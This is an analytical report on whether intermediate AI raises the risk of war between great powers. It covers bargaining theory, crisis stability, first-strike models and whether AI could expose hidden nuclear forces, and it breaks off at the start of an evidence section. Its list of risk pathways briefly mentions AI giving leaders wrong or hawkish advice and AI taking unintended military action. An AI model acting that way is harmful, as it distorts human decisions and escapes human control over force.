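# How AI short of transformative capability could raise the risk of war between great powers

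## What counts as intermediate AI, and why states fight costly wars

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that until recently required human thought, such as recognising objects in images, translating, writing computer code or planning. Armed forces and intelligence services use it to sort surveillance data, suggest targets, steer drones and look for weaknesses in an opponent's networks. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether such uses make war between the most powerful states more likely, and by how much. The debate is more about future AI that would remake the world economy than about the AI that states already have or will have soon, which could matter a great deal in a crisis even without such an effect.

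### Great powers and intermediate AI

A great power is a state strong enough to fight any other on roughly equal terms and to shape events far from its borders. The United States and China qualify on every measure. Russia qualifies because of its military spending and nuclear arsenal. Its economy is only about a fifth the size of the American one, even after adjusting for price differences, according to *Great power conflict*, a survey by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The survey also includes India, which has nuclear weapons, a very large economy and a disputed border with China.

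Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Intermediate AI falls short of that but still matters for war, intelligence or the economy, and it includes systems already in use. The distinction depends on AI's effects in the world, to which test scores are a poor guide. A model that beat every human expert on every written exam would still be intermediate if ministries and firms had barely begun to use it. Factories also took time to make full use of electricity. They first used it as a plain substitute for centralised mechanical power, according to *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026).

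A program that could only pick out submarines from ocean noise would fail any general test of intelligence, but it might upset the nuclear balance while the economy carried on as before, so it too is intermediate, and dangerous. A case that is harder to classify comes from Pruet and colleagues, who ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Navies would face about a century's worth of progress by 2040, within the planned service life of submarines that the United States is still building. A tenfold speed-up counts as intermediate if it is confined to one field and transformative if it extends across all of science and industry, but the label is not much help for some cases in between.

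AI in late 2026 is still intermediate. In February, Pruet and colleagues judged that AI output could not yet "qualitatively change the foundations of power for a nation", either because the models were too weak or because nobody had found the right way to use them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no country's economy or armed forces have changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The intermediate period may be short. Miles Brundage, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), forecast that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable work done on a computer. But Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly enough that its military uses will remain unsettled for years. The length of the period matters because,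 as Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection, a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have is itself a source of miscalculation. A short period would mean fewer years of this uncertainty, but it would also give a state that fears falling behind less time to find an alternative to force.

### Why costly wars need an explanation

In this report, a pathway is a causal chain from an AI capability, or a belief about one, to a decision to fight or escalate. Most pathways end in someone choosing war, which is puzzling because war kills people and destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided between them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they don't divide it instead of fighting.

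Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 20. War is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each on average, and both would do better with any split that gives each of them between 30 and 70. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let state A win with probability $p$, and let the costs of war be $c_A$ and $c_B$. State A would rather accept any share above $p - c_A$ than fight, and state B would rather give A any share below $p + c_B$ than fight. The range between these two limits has width $c_A + c_B$, the total cost of the war, so as long as fighting costs something, there are deals that both sides should prefer to war.

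The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, that there is one true probability of victory even if nobody knows it, and that the prize is divisible. The last assumption seems weakest, since states do not usually divide disputed islands. Fearon replies that states can nearly always add side payments or link one issue to another, and that they once did so freely. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He thinks that when modern leaders find an issue indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics. Taiwan fits that description fairly well, because what each side sees at stake is hard to divide. 80,000 Hours notes that China sees the island as a matter of territorial integrity and past injustice, while the United States sees it as a test of democratic ideals and of its reputation for defending its friends.

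Several familiar explanations of war look incomplete in this light because they leave out what prevented a settlement. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they pass up a deal that would spare them the losses of war. A leader's hope of gaining from war is not enough either, since a settlement could have offered the same gain without those losses.

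States can also end up at war because they misjudge their strength. If both sides in the example feel certain of victory, each values war at 80 and will accept nothing less, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. Milder optimism still leaves room for a deal. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 60%, each wants at least 40, and any deal from 40 to 60 is acceptable to both. The range closes only when each side puts its chance at 70%. The two sides cannot simply share what they know, because each gains by bluffing. A state that looks stronger or more determined than it is gets better terms, so its rival has good reason to discount what it says.

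By the same arithmetic, if the cost of war falls to 5 for each side, the range of deals shrinks to 45–55. That range closes if both sides are only 55% confident of winning. Lower costs do not by themselves rule out a deal, but they leave much less room for error.

Bargains also fail because of commitment problems, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal that both prefer to war. An even split today is worth little to a state whose rival will soon be strong enough to demand 80 percent. This problem leads to preventive attacks, in which a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. A related problem leads to pre-emptive attacks, in which a state strikes because it believes an enemy attack is imminent and neither side can credibly promise to hold back.

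Finally, a ruler who suffers little from a war and expects to keep power by fighting may turn down a deal that would suit the country. Diversionary war, which leaders start to draw attention away from trouble at home, is one example. Fearon leaves such cases out of his model, which treats each state as a single actor, but he considers them very important in practice.

### Nuclear deterrence and its state in 2026

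Nuclear weapons make all-out war so destructive that almost any settlement is better. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike and be used to retaliate. Submarines at sea are the standard example, and missiles on trucks and dispersed bombers serve the same purpose. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon takes up the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the American population. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an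 invasion very unattractive, and the thousands of extra warheads the United States has do little to change that.

Deterrence does not rule out war between nuclear powers. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a side with a better army. But both sides may keep bidding, and both care a lot about the outcome in places such as Taiwan.

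A second-strike force also depends on the nuclear command system, which consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Satellites and radars detect launches, officers judge whether the signals are real, a leader decides how to respond, and secure links carry the order to crews. A missile that survives an attack is useless if the order never reaches its crew, so counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, also target its command system. A state that fears losing its missiles or its command links may adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. This protects the missiles but makes the state rely on its sensors being right. All of these arrangements affect crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a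 crisis gains by attacking first out of fear of being attacked.

Fearon doubts that AI will undo all this. He deliberately uses the term "artificial general intelligence" for everything from today's models to systems far beyond human ability, and he thinks even systems far beyond human ability are unlikely to give a state high confidence that it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. If he is right, intermediate systems are even less likely to do so. But he accepts that AI could slightly improve the odds of a successful first strike, and that the steps a threatened state takes to restore its deterrent may create dangers of their own.

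No treaty would now restrain those steps. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, held each country to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the old ceilings. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Daryl Kimball, Arms Control Association, 2026) says Donald Trump turned the offer down, while *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) says Washington never formally answered it. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed a declaration. Its two sentences on nuclear weapons reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise a dialogue on reducing the risks (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State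 Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). As of December no negotiations on arms limits were under way.

Meanwhile, nuclear arsenals are growing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. China is expanding its arsenal fastest. Lewis cites official American figures of more than 600 warheads for China and about 4,600 for Russia, against 3,748 for the United States in 2023, and expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030. Even then, China would have about a quarter as many as either of the others, according to SIPRI findings reported by Defence Industry Europe. The gap in launchers is much narrower. Lewis counts 659 deployed American missiles and bombers, 540 Russian and about 492 Chinese, and China could add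 some 150 more if it fills every silo.

A larger Chinese force is harder to destroy in one blow, which ought to make Beijing less nervous in a crisis. But Lewis worries that it will put pressure on Washington to add warheads and then launchers, and on Moscow to follow. The American and Russian launcher totals he gives date from September 2022, the last time the two governments exchanged them. Since then each has had to rely more on its own intelligence about the other, so each is more likely to misjudge the other's strength, with or without AI.

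### What it means to raise the risk

AI can raise the risk of war without making war likely. Its effect is easiest to think of as a multiplier on a base rate, the yearly chance of war that would exist anyway. 80,000 Hours counts about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, or 2% a year. Nuclear deterrence, trade, the spread of democracy and international institutions may all have lowered that rate, and the great powers have avoided direct war since 1945. But even at a constant 2% a year, a peace that long would occur about one time in five, so it is only weak evidence that the rate has fallen. After adjusting the historical rate downwards, the survey estimates a 45% chance of a major great-power war over 77 years, or just under 0.8% a year if the risk is constant.

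Estimates for nuclear war are less reliable. In March 2023, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 11% chance of a large nuclear war by 2070, meaning one in which two countries each detonate at least fifty warheads abroad, or three countries at least ten each. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.25% a year. The forecast predates the end of New START.

Here is what a 50% increase in the yearly risk would do in each case.

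| Estimate | Yearly chance | Chance over 20 years | Chance over 20 years with yearly risk up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war, historical frequency (80,000 Hours) | 2% | 33% | 46% |
| Major great-power war, adjusted rate (80,000 Hours) | about 0.8% | 14% | 21% |
| Large nuclear war (Metaculus, 2023) | about 0.25% | 5% | 7% |

The annual risk rises only slightly, from 2% to 3% at most. Over two decades, though, this adds between two and thirteen percentage points to the cumulative risk, which is a lot when the event could kill tens of millions of people. The 50% increase is only an illustration. Nobody could estimate such a multiplier from the historical record, because it would take centuries to distinguish a rate of two wars a century from a rate of three. The multiplier would also vary, since AI might add almost nothing to the risk in a quiet year but a great deal during a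 week of confrontation over Taiwan. The case for or against a higher risk therefore has to examine each pathway separately.

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American research organisation, made a start on this in a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Their six hypotheses fit the bargaining view fairly well:

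- **Shifts in the balance of power.** A state that gains a large advantage from AI may see new opportunities for aggression. In Fearon's terms this should only move the deal in its favour, unless the two sides disagree about how large the advantage is.
- **Preventive war.** A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage may attack first, which is the commitment problem again.
- **Cheaper aggression.** If AI cuts the human and material costs of fighting, the range of acceptable deals narrows.
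- **Upheaval at home.** Leaders facing economic and social disruption may look for a conflict abroad.
- **Accidents.** AI may take military action that nobody intended and so start or worsen a crisis. No bargain has to fail first.
- **Distorted decisions.** AI tools may give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make this worse.

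Burdette and his colleagues conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and international institutions add further protection. The historical record partly supports that judgement. It is also compatible with a large increase in risk, because a risk that rises from 2% to 3% a year still leaves war unlikely in any given year. Of the six, shifting power and distorted judgement deserve the most attention, because they worsen the two problems that Fearon found can stop even rational leaders from reaching a deal. The protections are also weakest against these two. Deterrence depends on leaders' estimates of what they would lose in a war, and bad advice distorts those estimates.

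The list has no separate entry for a nuclear first strike. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to launch a planned one merely because AI has made it more likely to succeed. He is more concerned about an intense crisis or the first days of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike.

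## When fear of being attacked first makes striking first rational

A government that doesn't want war may still start one if it thinks waiting is more dangerous. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compared its position to that of a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects the same of him, and so may fire in what he believes is self-defence. Schelling called the military version of this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

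### Crisis stability and related ideas

A crisis is stable when fear of being attacked first gives neither side a reason to attack. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines crisis stability more narrowly, as a situation in which neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first because the other seems about to. Under this definition, firing a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a conventional war would not count as crisis instability, though the result might be just as bad.

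Arms-race stability concerns the same fear over a longer period. An arms race is stable in Acton's sense if neither side feels it must enlarge or improve its arsenal for fear that the other would gain by striking first in a future crisis. Worry about a first strike can also lead a state to move the weapons it already has. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. According to Acton, this seems to be partly why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

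Deterrence, a broader idea than crisis stability, uses the threat of retaliation to restrain a state that would like to attack. Crisis stability is about a state that would rather not attack at all. A measure can strengthen one and weaken the other. For example, sending bombers and mobile missiles out of their bases in a crisis makes retaliation more certain, but the other side may see it as preparation for an attack.

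All of this concerns pre-emptive attack, where an enemy attack seems imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai and Israeli leaders thought war was close. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, because Iraq was not about to attack but the reactor might have given it a nuclear weapon years later.

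### The simplest model

Suppose peace costs a state 0, striking first costs it $a$, and being struck first costs it $b$, which is more than $a$. The state believes there is a probability $p$ that the other side will strike. If it strikes first it pays $a$ for certain. If it waits it pays $b$ with probability $p$, or $pb$ on average. Striking first is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{a}{b}.$$

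Let $b$ be 100. When both sides have secure second-strike forces, $a$ is nearly as large, because the victim's surviving weapons will devastate the attacker. If $a$ is 95, the state should strike only if it is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. Suppose a new technology lets it destroy many more of the enemy's weapons in a first strike, so that $a$ falls to 60 and the threshold drops to 60%. Striking first would still be a catastrophe that nobody would choose for gain, but a leader could now choose it on much weaker evidence of an attack.

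The threshold depends on how much a state loses from each of two mistakes. A state that attacks an enemy who was never going to strike gives up peace and loses $a$. A state that waits for an enemy who does strike loses $b - a$ more than if it had struck first. With $b$ at 100, the loss from the first mistake is nineteen times the loss from the second when $a$ is 95, but only one and a half times when $a$ is 60. Schelling's own condition compares the same two losses in a more general form, where the result of striking also depends on what the other side does.

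Protection raises the threshold again. If hardened silos, dispersed launchers and reliable warning cut $b$ from 100 to 75 while $a$ stays at 60, the threshold rises from 60% to 80%. The same measures leave more weapons to retaliate with, so the other side would also suffer more if it struck first. Schelling concluded from this that a state can gain by paying to improve its opponent's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise.

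### Whether fear feeds on itself

Each state also has to consider the other's threshold, because one state's vulnerability can endanger the other. Suppose state A's threshold is 95% and state B's is 60%, and both know there is a 70% chance that A will attack for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as a technical fault or a disobedient commander. That is enough for B to strike. A can work this out, so it expects an attack with near certainty and strikes as well, despite its high threshold.

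Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small fear of attack could grow as two rational players worry about each other's worries. In his basic model, this "multiplier" adds nothing unless the original danger is already enough to make one of them strike. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5, so a player does better by attacking once the chance that the other will attack exceeds 50%. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both still prefer to hold back, both know it, and the danger does not grow. If one side's chance is 80%, both attack. Schelling described the effect as all-or-none.

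The multiplier, by which each side's fear increases the other's, returns when states respond to danger by degrees. A frightened person becomes more likely to shoot without deciding to, and a divided cabinet becomes more likely to vote to attack. Schelling's most important case is an imperfect warning system. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will require less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to fire at a false alarm. The other side then has reason to require less evidence too. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill 1990) describes a similar, later model by Barry Nalebuff, in which an event in a crisis raises each government's estimate that the other will strike, and the governments keep raising their estimates in response to each other until the estimates settle.

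As an illustration, suppose each side's chance of attacking starts at 10% and rises by $k$ points for every point of danger it sees in the other, so that $p = 0.10 + kp$. The chance settles at 20% if $k$ is 0.5, at 50% if $k$ is 0.8, and at 67% if $k$ is 0.85. The increase from 0.8 to 0.85 takes the chance past a threshold of 60% but not one of 95%. Two slightly jumpier states can therefore go from a tense peace to war if first-strike advantages are large, and can stay at peace if they are small.

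In Schelling's symmetrical version, both sides would be better off if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive, and best off with no warning systems at all. He saw that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. An inspector can count radars, but the danger depends on how long officers will wait to be sure an attack is real, which nobody can observe in advance.

### Estimating the advantage of striking first

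The simple model takes $a$ and $b$ as given. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, a report by Glenn Kent and David Thaler from the end of the Cold War, shows how to estimate them from actual arsenals. It simulates a nuclear exchange and calculates the cost to each superpower of going first and of going second. Dividing the first cost by the second gives the ratio $a/b$ for each side, and multiplying the two ratios gives an index of first-strike stability. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first, and lower values mean a stronger incentive to do so.

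Using both ratios shows an effect that a single threshold would miss: a technology held by only one state can give both states a stronger reason to strike first. Suppose both sides start with a ratio of 0.95, which gives an index of 0.90. One side then acquires a technology for finding the other's missiles, and its cost of striking first falls from 95 to 60. The other side would now lose more by waiting, so its $b$ rises, say from 100 to 120, and its ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.79. The index drops to about 0.48.

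Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. They also found that the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than the totals, so cuts alone might reduce stability. A land-based missile with several warheads is a tempting target because one or two incoming warheads can destroy them all. On this reasoning, the end of New START's ceilings matters less for crisis stability than where the United States, Russia and China put any weapons they add.

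Missile defence can also make striking first more attractive, though this is less obvious because defences should lower $b$ too. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences generally erode stability. A defence that could not stop a full attack may cope with the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike, and then it lowers $a$ by more than it lowers $b$. If $a$ falls from 60 to 40 and $b$ only from 100 to 90, the threshold falls from 60% to 44%. O'Neill (1987), in *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems*, used a different index and reached much the same view, except for defences that are very large and designed so that whoever strikes first has no advantage in attacking the other's defences.

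These models measure only part of crisis stability. Acton points out that analysts concentrated on silos and missile accuracy because they could measure them, and left out emotion, pressure, bad advice and poor communication. The analysts also assumed a massive first strike meant to disarm the enemy, whereas he thinks a frightened state is much more likely to fire a few nuclear weapons in the hope of scaring its opponent into backing down. He argues that a modern account also has to include conventional weapons that can destroy nuclear forces, which early Cold War planners did not have to worry about.

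### Backing down

In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) objected that the usual reasoning pays too much attention to first-strike advantages. He described games that remain completely stable despite such advantages, and identified four general conditions that guarantee this stability. The simple model overstates the likelihood of war partly because it gives a state only two choices. In a real crisis, a state can also give way. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) describes a nuclear crisis as a series of choices between quitting and hanging on at greater risk.

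Suppose backing down means a loss of 20 and ends the danger. Waiting is then the best choice while $p$ is below 20%, and backing down is best above that. Striking first is never best, whether the loss from it is 95 or 60, so neither side has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. This only requires that leaders prefer losing the dispute to fighting a nuclear war, as most would.

The objection is weaker if a concession might not stop the attack. Let $q$ be the chance that the enemy strikes anyway, because it does not believe the concession or has already given the order. The expected loss from backing down is then $20 + 100q$. If the expected loss from striking first is 95, backing down is better as long as $q$ is below 75%, but if that loss falls to 60, $q$ has to be below 40%. Technology that makes a first strike more effective therefore also makes a state less willing to rely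 on a concession. Bracken and Shubik (1993) similarly found, in two enriched versions of an escalation model, that the solution could switch from restraint to pre-emption depending on the structure of the game and the values they gave to the outcomes.

States may also wait too long to back down. Powell's brinkmanship crises arise when it is unclear which side will tolerate more risk, so each has some reason to think the other will give way first. Both may then hold out until events get out of control. In 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan any nuclear use over Berlin mainly to raise the risk to Moscow, and only secondarily for the military value of the targets. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) recounts the reply of the defence official Paul Nitze, who expected each side to respond with more weapons than the other had just used, until one decided to exploit the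 advantages of a first strike. Powell's objection is still a good one early in a crisis, when there is time to negotiate, but it is much less reassuring once weapons are in use.

### The record of pre-emptive wars

Pre-emptive wars are very rare. An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, cites a study in which the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three in a century: World War I, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six Day War of 1967. According to the essay, they are rare because states can seldom tell whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or defensive. In the model's terms, $p$ rarely gets close to the threshold.

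Gavin adds that Schelling and his colleagues overstated the role of military technology in causing war because they had a simplistic view of the past, in which surprise attacks, accidents and arms races had produced the world wars. Acton replies to critics of this kind that politics does cause most conflicts, but that crisis stability matters once a political conflict has become severe.

No state has ever used nuclear weapons out of fear that another was about to, although states have feared such attacks and planned to pre-empt them. Chinese forces went on alert in October 1969 because the defence minister, Lin Biao, feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed aircraft from them, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely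 on pre-empting an American attack.

This is evidence for restraint, but there is not much of it. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war between them had been 1% every year, they would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for 77 years. The cryptographer Martin Hellman points out that at the same yearly rate, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in their lifetime. At 0.1% a year, the chance over an 85-year lifetime would still be about 8%. Reiter's list is also less reassuring about great powers than its short length suggests. It includes World War I, though historians still argue about how far pre-emption explains that war. It also includes China's intervention in Korea, when China had no nuclear weapons and attacked the forces of a state that did.

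First-strike advantages can contribute to war even when they are too small to cause it alone. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains this using the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100 and a war costing each side 20, that range ran from 30 to 70. If whoever attacks first wins 60% of the time, each side can expect 40 from attacking, and the range shrinks to 40–60. At 70% only an even split is left, and above that at least one side would gain by attacking under any deal. Gompert and Libicki argue that American and Chinese conventional strategies already create an incentive to strike first, because each side's forces target the other's and could do serious damage within days or hours.

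A nuclear first-strike advantage might also prevent some wars. States have more reason not to start a conventional war if it could easily turn nuclear. NATO deliberately sought this link during the Cold War and called it "coupling". In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) uses a simple model to predict when this trade-off between nuclear stability and conventional peace holds. Where it does, a technology that weakens crisis stability could make great-power wars less frequent but much more destructive.

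### What AI could change

AI could affect all three quantities in the model. AI that helped an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, or cut the links that carry launch orders, would lower $a$ because fewer weapons would survive to retaliate. The same capability would raise $b$ for the state under threat. AI that improved decoys, concealment or the security of communications would have the opposite effects.

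AI could raise or lower the belief $p$. The *Introduction* to the 2026 roundtable that included Gavin's essay suggests that AI could help leaders pick out real signals from a mass of intelligence and so avoid misreading an opponent. But it also warns that a state worried about its forces may adopt launch on warning or give field commanders authority to fire, and either step would give its rival more to fear. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, expects AI to increase misperception on balance. Russian thinking about deterrence puts more weight on pre-emption and deliberate ambiguity than Western thinking does, and she argues that systems built on these different assumptions may misread each other's signals. Her argument is conceptual and does not rest on evidence about AI that Russia has used.

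The effect of a misreading depends on the other two quantities. If faulty analysis raised a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to 70%, striking first would be justified with a threshold of 60% but not with one of 95%.

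## Whether AI can expose hidden nuclear forces

Many of the nuclear weapons likely to survive a first strike are the ones the attacker cannot find. Picking out faint patterns in huge amounts of data is something AI does well. The argument that this raises the risk of war has four premises:

1. A state's power to retaliate depends on hiding some of its nuclear weapons.
2. AI can combine satellite, radar, acoustic and radio data quickly enough to find them.
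3. States will notice that this has happened, or believe that it has.
4. The exposed state will adopt a riskier posture or strike first.

Few people dispute that a state's ability to retaliate depends on keeping its nuclear weapons hidden. Most of the disagreement is over whether AI can find them. But a state that fears exposure may act while its weapons are still safe, so AI could raise the risk of war even if it cannot find them.

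### How launchers and submarines hide

States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening and concealment. An enemy knows where a hardened missile silo is but needs a nearly direct hit to destroy it. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argue that more accurate weapons have weakened hardening and that a revolution in remote sensing has weakened concealment. AI matters mostly as a threat to concealment, because silo locations are already known.

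On land, Russia and China hide missiles by putting them on large trucks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the trucks shelter under netting and bridges and in tunnels, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. An attacker would have to find all of them deep inside enemy territory and destroy them within minutes or hours, while also attacking every other part of the arsenal. The United States has no such launchers because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways.

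Submarines have more room and better cover. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and shipping noise increasingly masks. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. American missile submarines can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean directly from port and patrol largely alone. Chinese and Russian ones are noisier and their ports are close to American allies, so they stay near home in "bastions" protected by aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines.

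### From detection to attack

To destroy a hidden launcher, an attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a launcher, track it and hit it with a warhead before it gets away. AI could help most with identification. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. It also has plenty of pictures of Chinese launchers to train software on, since China parades them through Beijing.

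Even a very good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose software recognises 97% of missile launchers and mistakes only 1% of similar lorries for them. If there are 100 launchers among 100,000 lorries, it will flag 97 launchers and about 1,000 lorries, so only one alarm in eleven is real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real. The usual way to do this is to combine several kinds of sensor, because a lorry that looks like a launcher from above may not weigh as much or send the same radio signals.

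Once the attacker has found a launcher, speed matters more than anything else. A launcher driving at 60 km/h covers a kilometre a minute, so after $t$ minutes it could be anywhere within $t$ kilometres of its last known position. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 km, the number needed to cover the possible area is roughly

$$N = \frac{\pi t^2}{\pi 3^2} = \left(\frac{t}{3}\right)^2.$$

A ten-minute delay requires about 11 warheads and a thirty-minute delay about 100. On completely open ground the figures would be somewhat higher, because circles leave gaps unless they overlap. But launchers mostly keep to roads, so in practice these figures are upper bounds. If a launcher can escape only along a single straight road, each warhead covers 6 km of it, and the number needed rises in proportion to the delay rather than to its square.

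| Delay | Distance the launcher could travel | Warheads, open ground | Warheads, single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 11 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 20 km | 44 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 100 | 10 |

Based on the open-ground figures, attacking 100 launchers would take about 1,100 warheads with a ten-minute delay and about 10,000 with a thirty-minute delay. The whole American stockpile is less than half of that 10,000.

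The delay includes both the analysis and the missile's flight. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China or Russia. If analysis takes another twenty minutes, the attacker needs about 280 warheads per launcher, and AI that cuts the analysis to one minute reduces this only to 107. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine close to the coast, the same software reduces the number from 100 to 13. Faster analysis therefore helps an attacker much more if it also has weapons nearby or weapons it can redirect in flight.

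To find submarines, AI would have to combine sonar with magnetic sensors, which pick up the disturbance a steel hull makes, and satellite radar, which may detect a faint wake on the surface. A single sighting is of little use because a submarine moving at only 10 km/h could be anywhere in more than 11,000 square kilometres of sea six hours later. Continuous tracking would probably need large numbers of underwater drones, and Winter-Levy points out that most of these have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their presence.

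### Why a disarming strike must be almost perfect

Suppose an attacker has a 97% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. The chance of destroying them all is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a 99.3% chance against each launcher, and to have a 95% chance, it needs 99.95%. Submarines are fewer, but each matters more because it may carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with a 90% chance of sinking each of six submarines at sea has a 53% chance of sinking all six.

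These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others. If a single hidden flaw could ruin the whole attack, such as a type of decoy that fools every sensor, 97% might mean a 97% chance of complete success and a 3% chance that all 100 launchers survive. The attacker would struggle to tell which situation it was in.

Fearon's defence of mutual vulnerability in Kreps and colleagues relies heavily on the difficulty of predicting whether a disarming strike would succeed. Such a strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Models and simulations rest on assumptions that only a war would test, so he does not see how even a far more capable AI could give a reliable estimate of success. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it without question and then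 risk the country on it.

The point about testing is strong, but it applies more to destroying weapons than to finding them. An intelligence agency could predict where a launcher will be the next day, check the prediction against the next satellite image, and repeat this for years until it might be justifiably confident in its peacetime tracking. But it could not check how the launchers would behave in a crisis, when crews would disperse and use decoys they had kept hidden until then.

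Some people think an imperfect strike could still be worth considering. In the example, a strike with a 5% chance of complete success would leave only three launchers on average. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think reducing the number of surviving weapons this far hardly matters, because even a few would devastate the attacker. American governments, however, have long favoured "damage limitation", because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says current American nuclear strategy rests partly on the premise that "victory is possible" in a nuclear war. Rivals of a government that holds this view know that every improvement in tracking has some value to it.

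The opposite view is that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies, attributes this view to optimists. It fits a leader choosing in peacetime between attacking and leaving things as they are. But in a crisis, when the same leader expects to suffer a nuclear attack anyway, a strike that saves eighteen cities looks much more attractive.

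### Evidence that hiding has become harder

The concern that AI could expose hidden nuclear forces predates today's systems. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, warned that better predictions from a growing number of sensors could make states doubt their missiles and submarines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that techniques for finding mobile missiles were already giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear forces.

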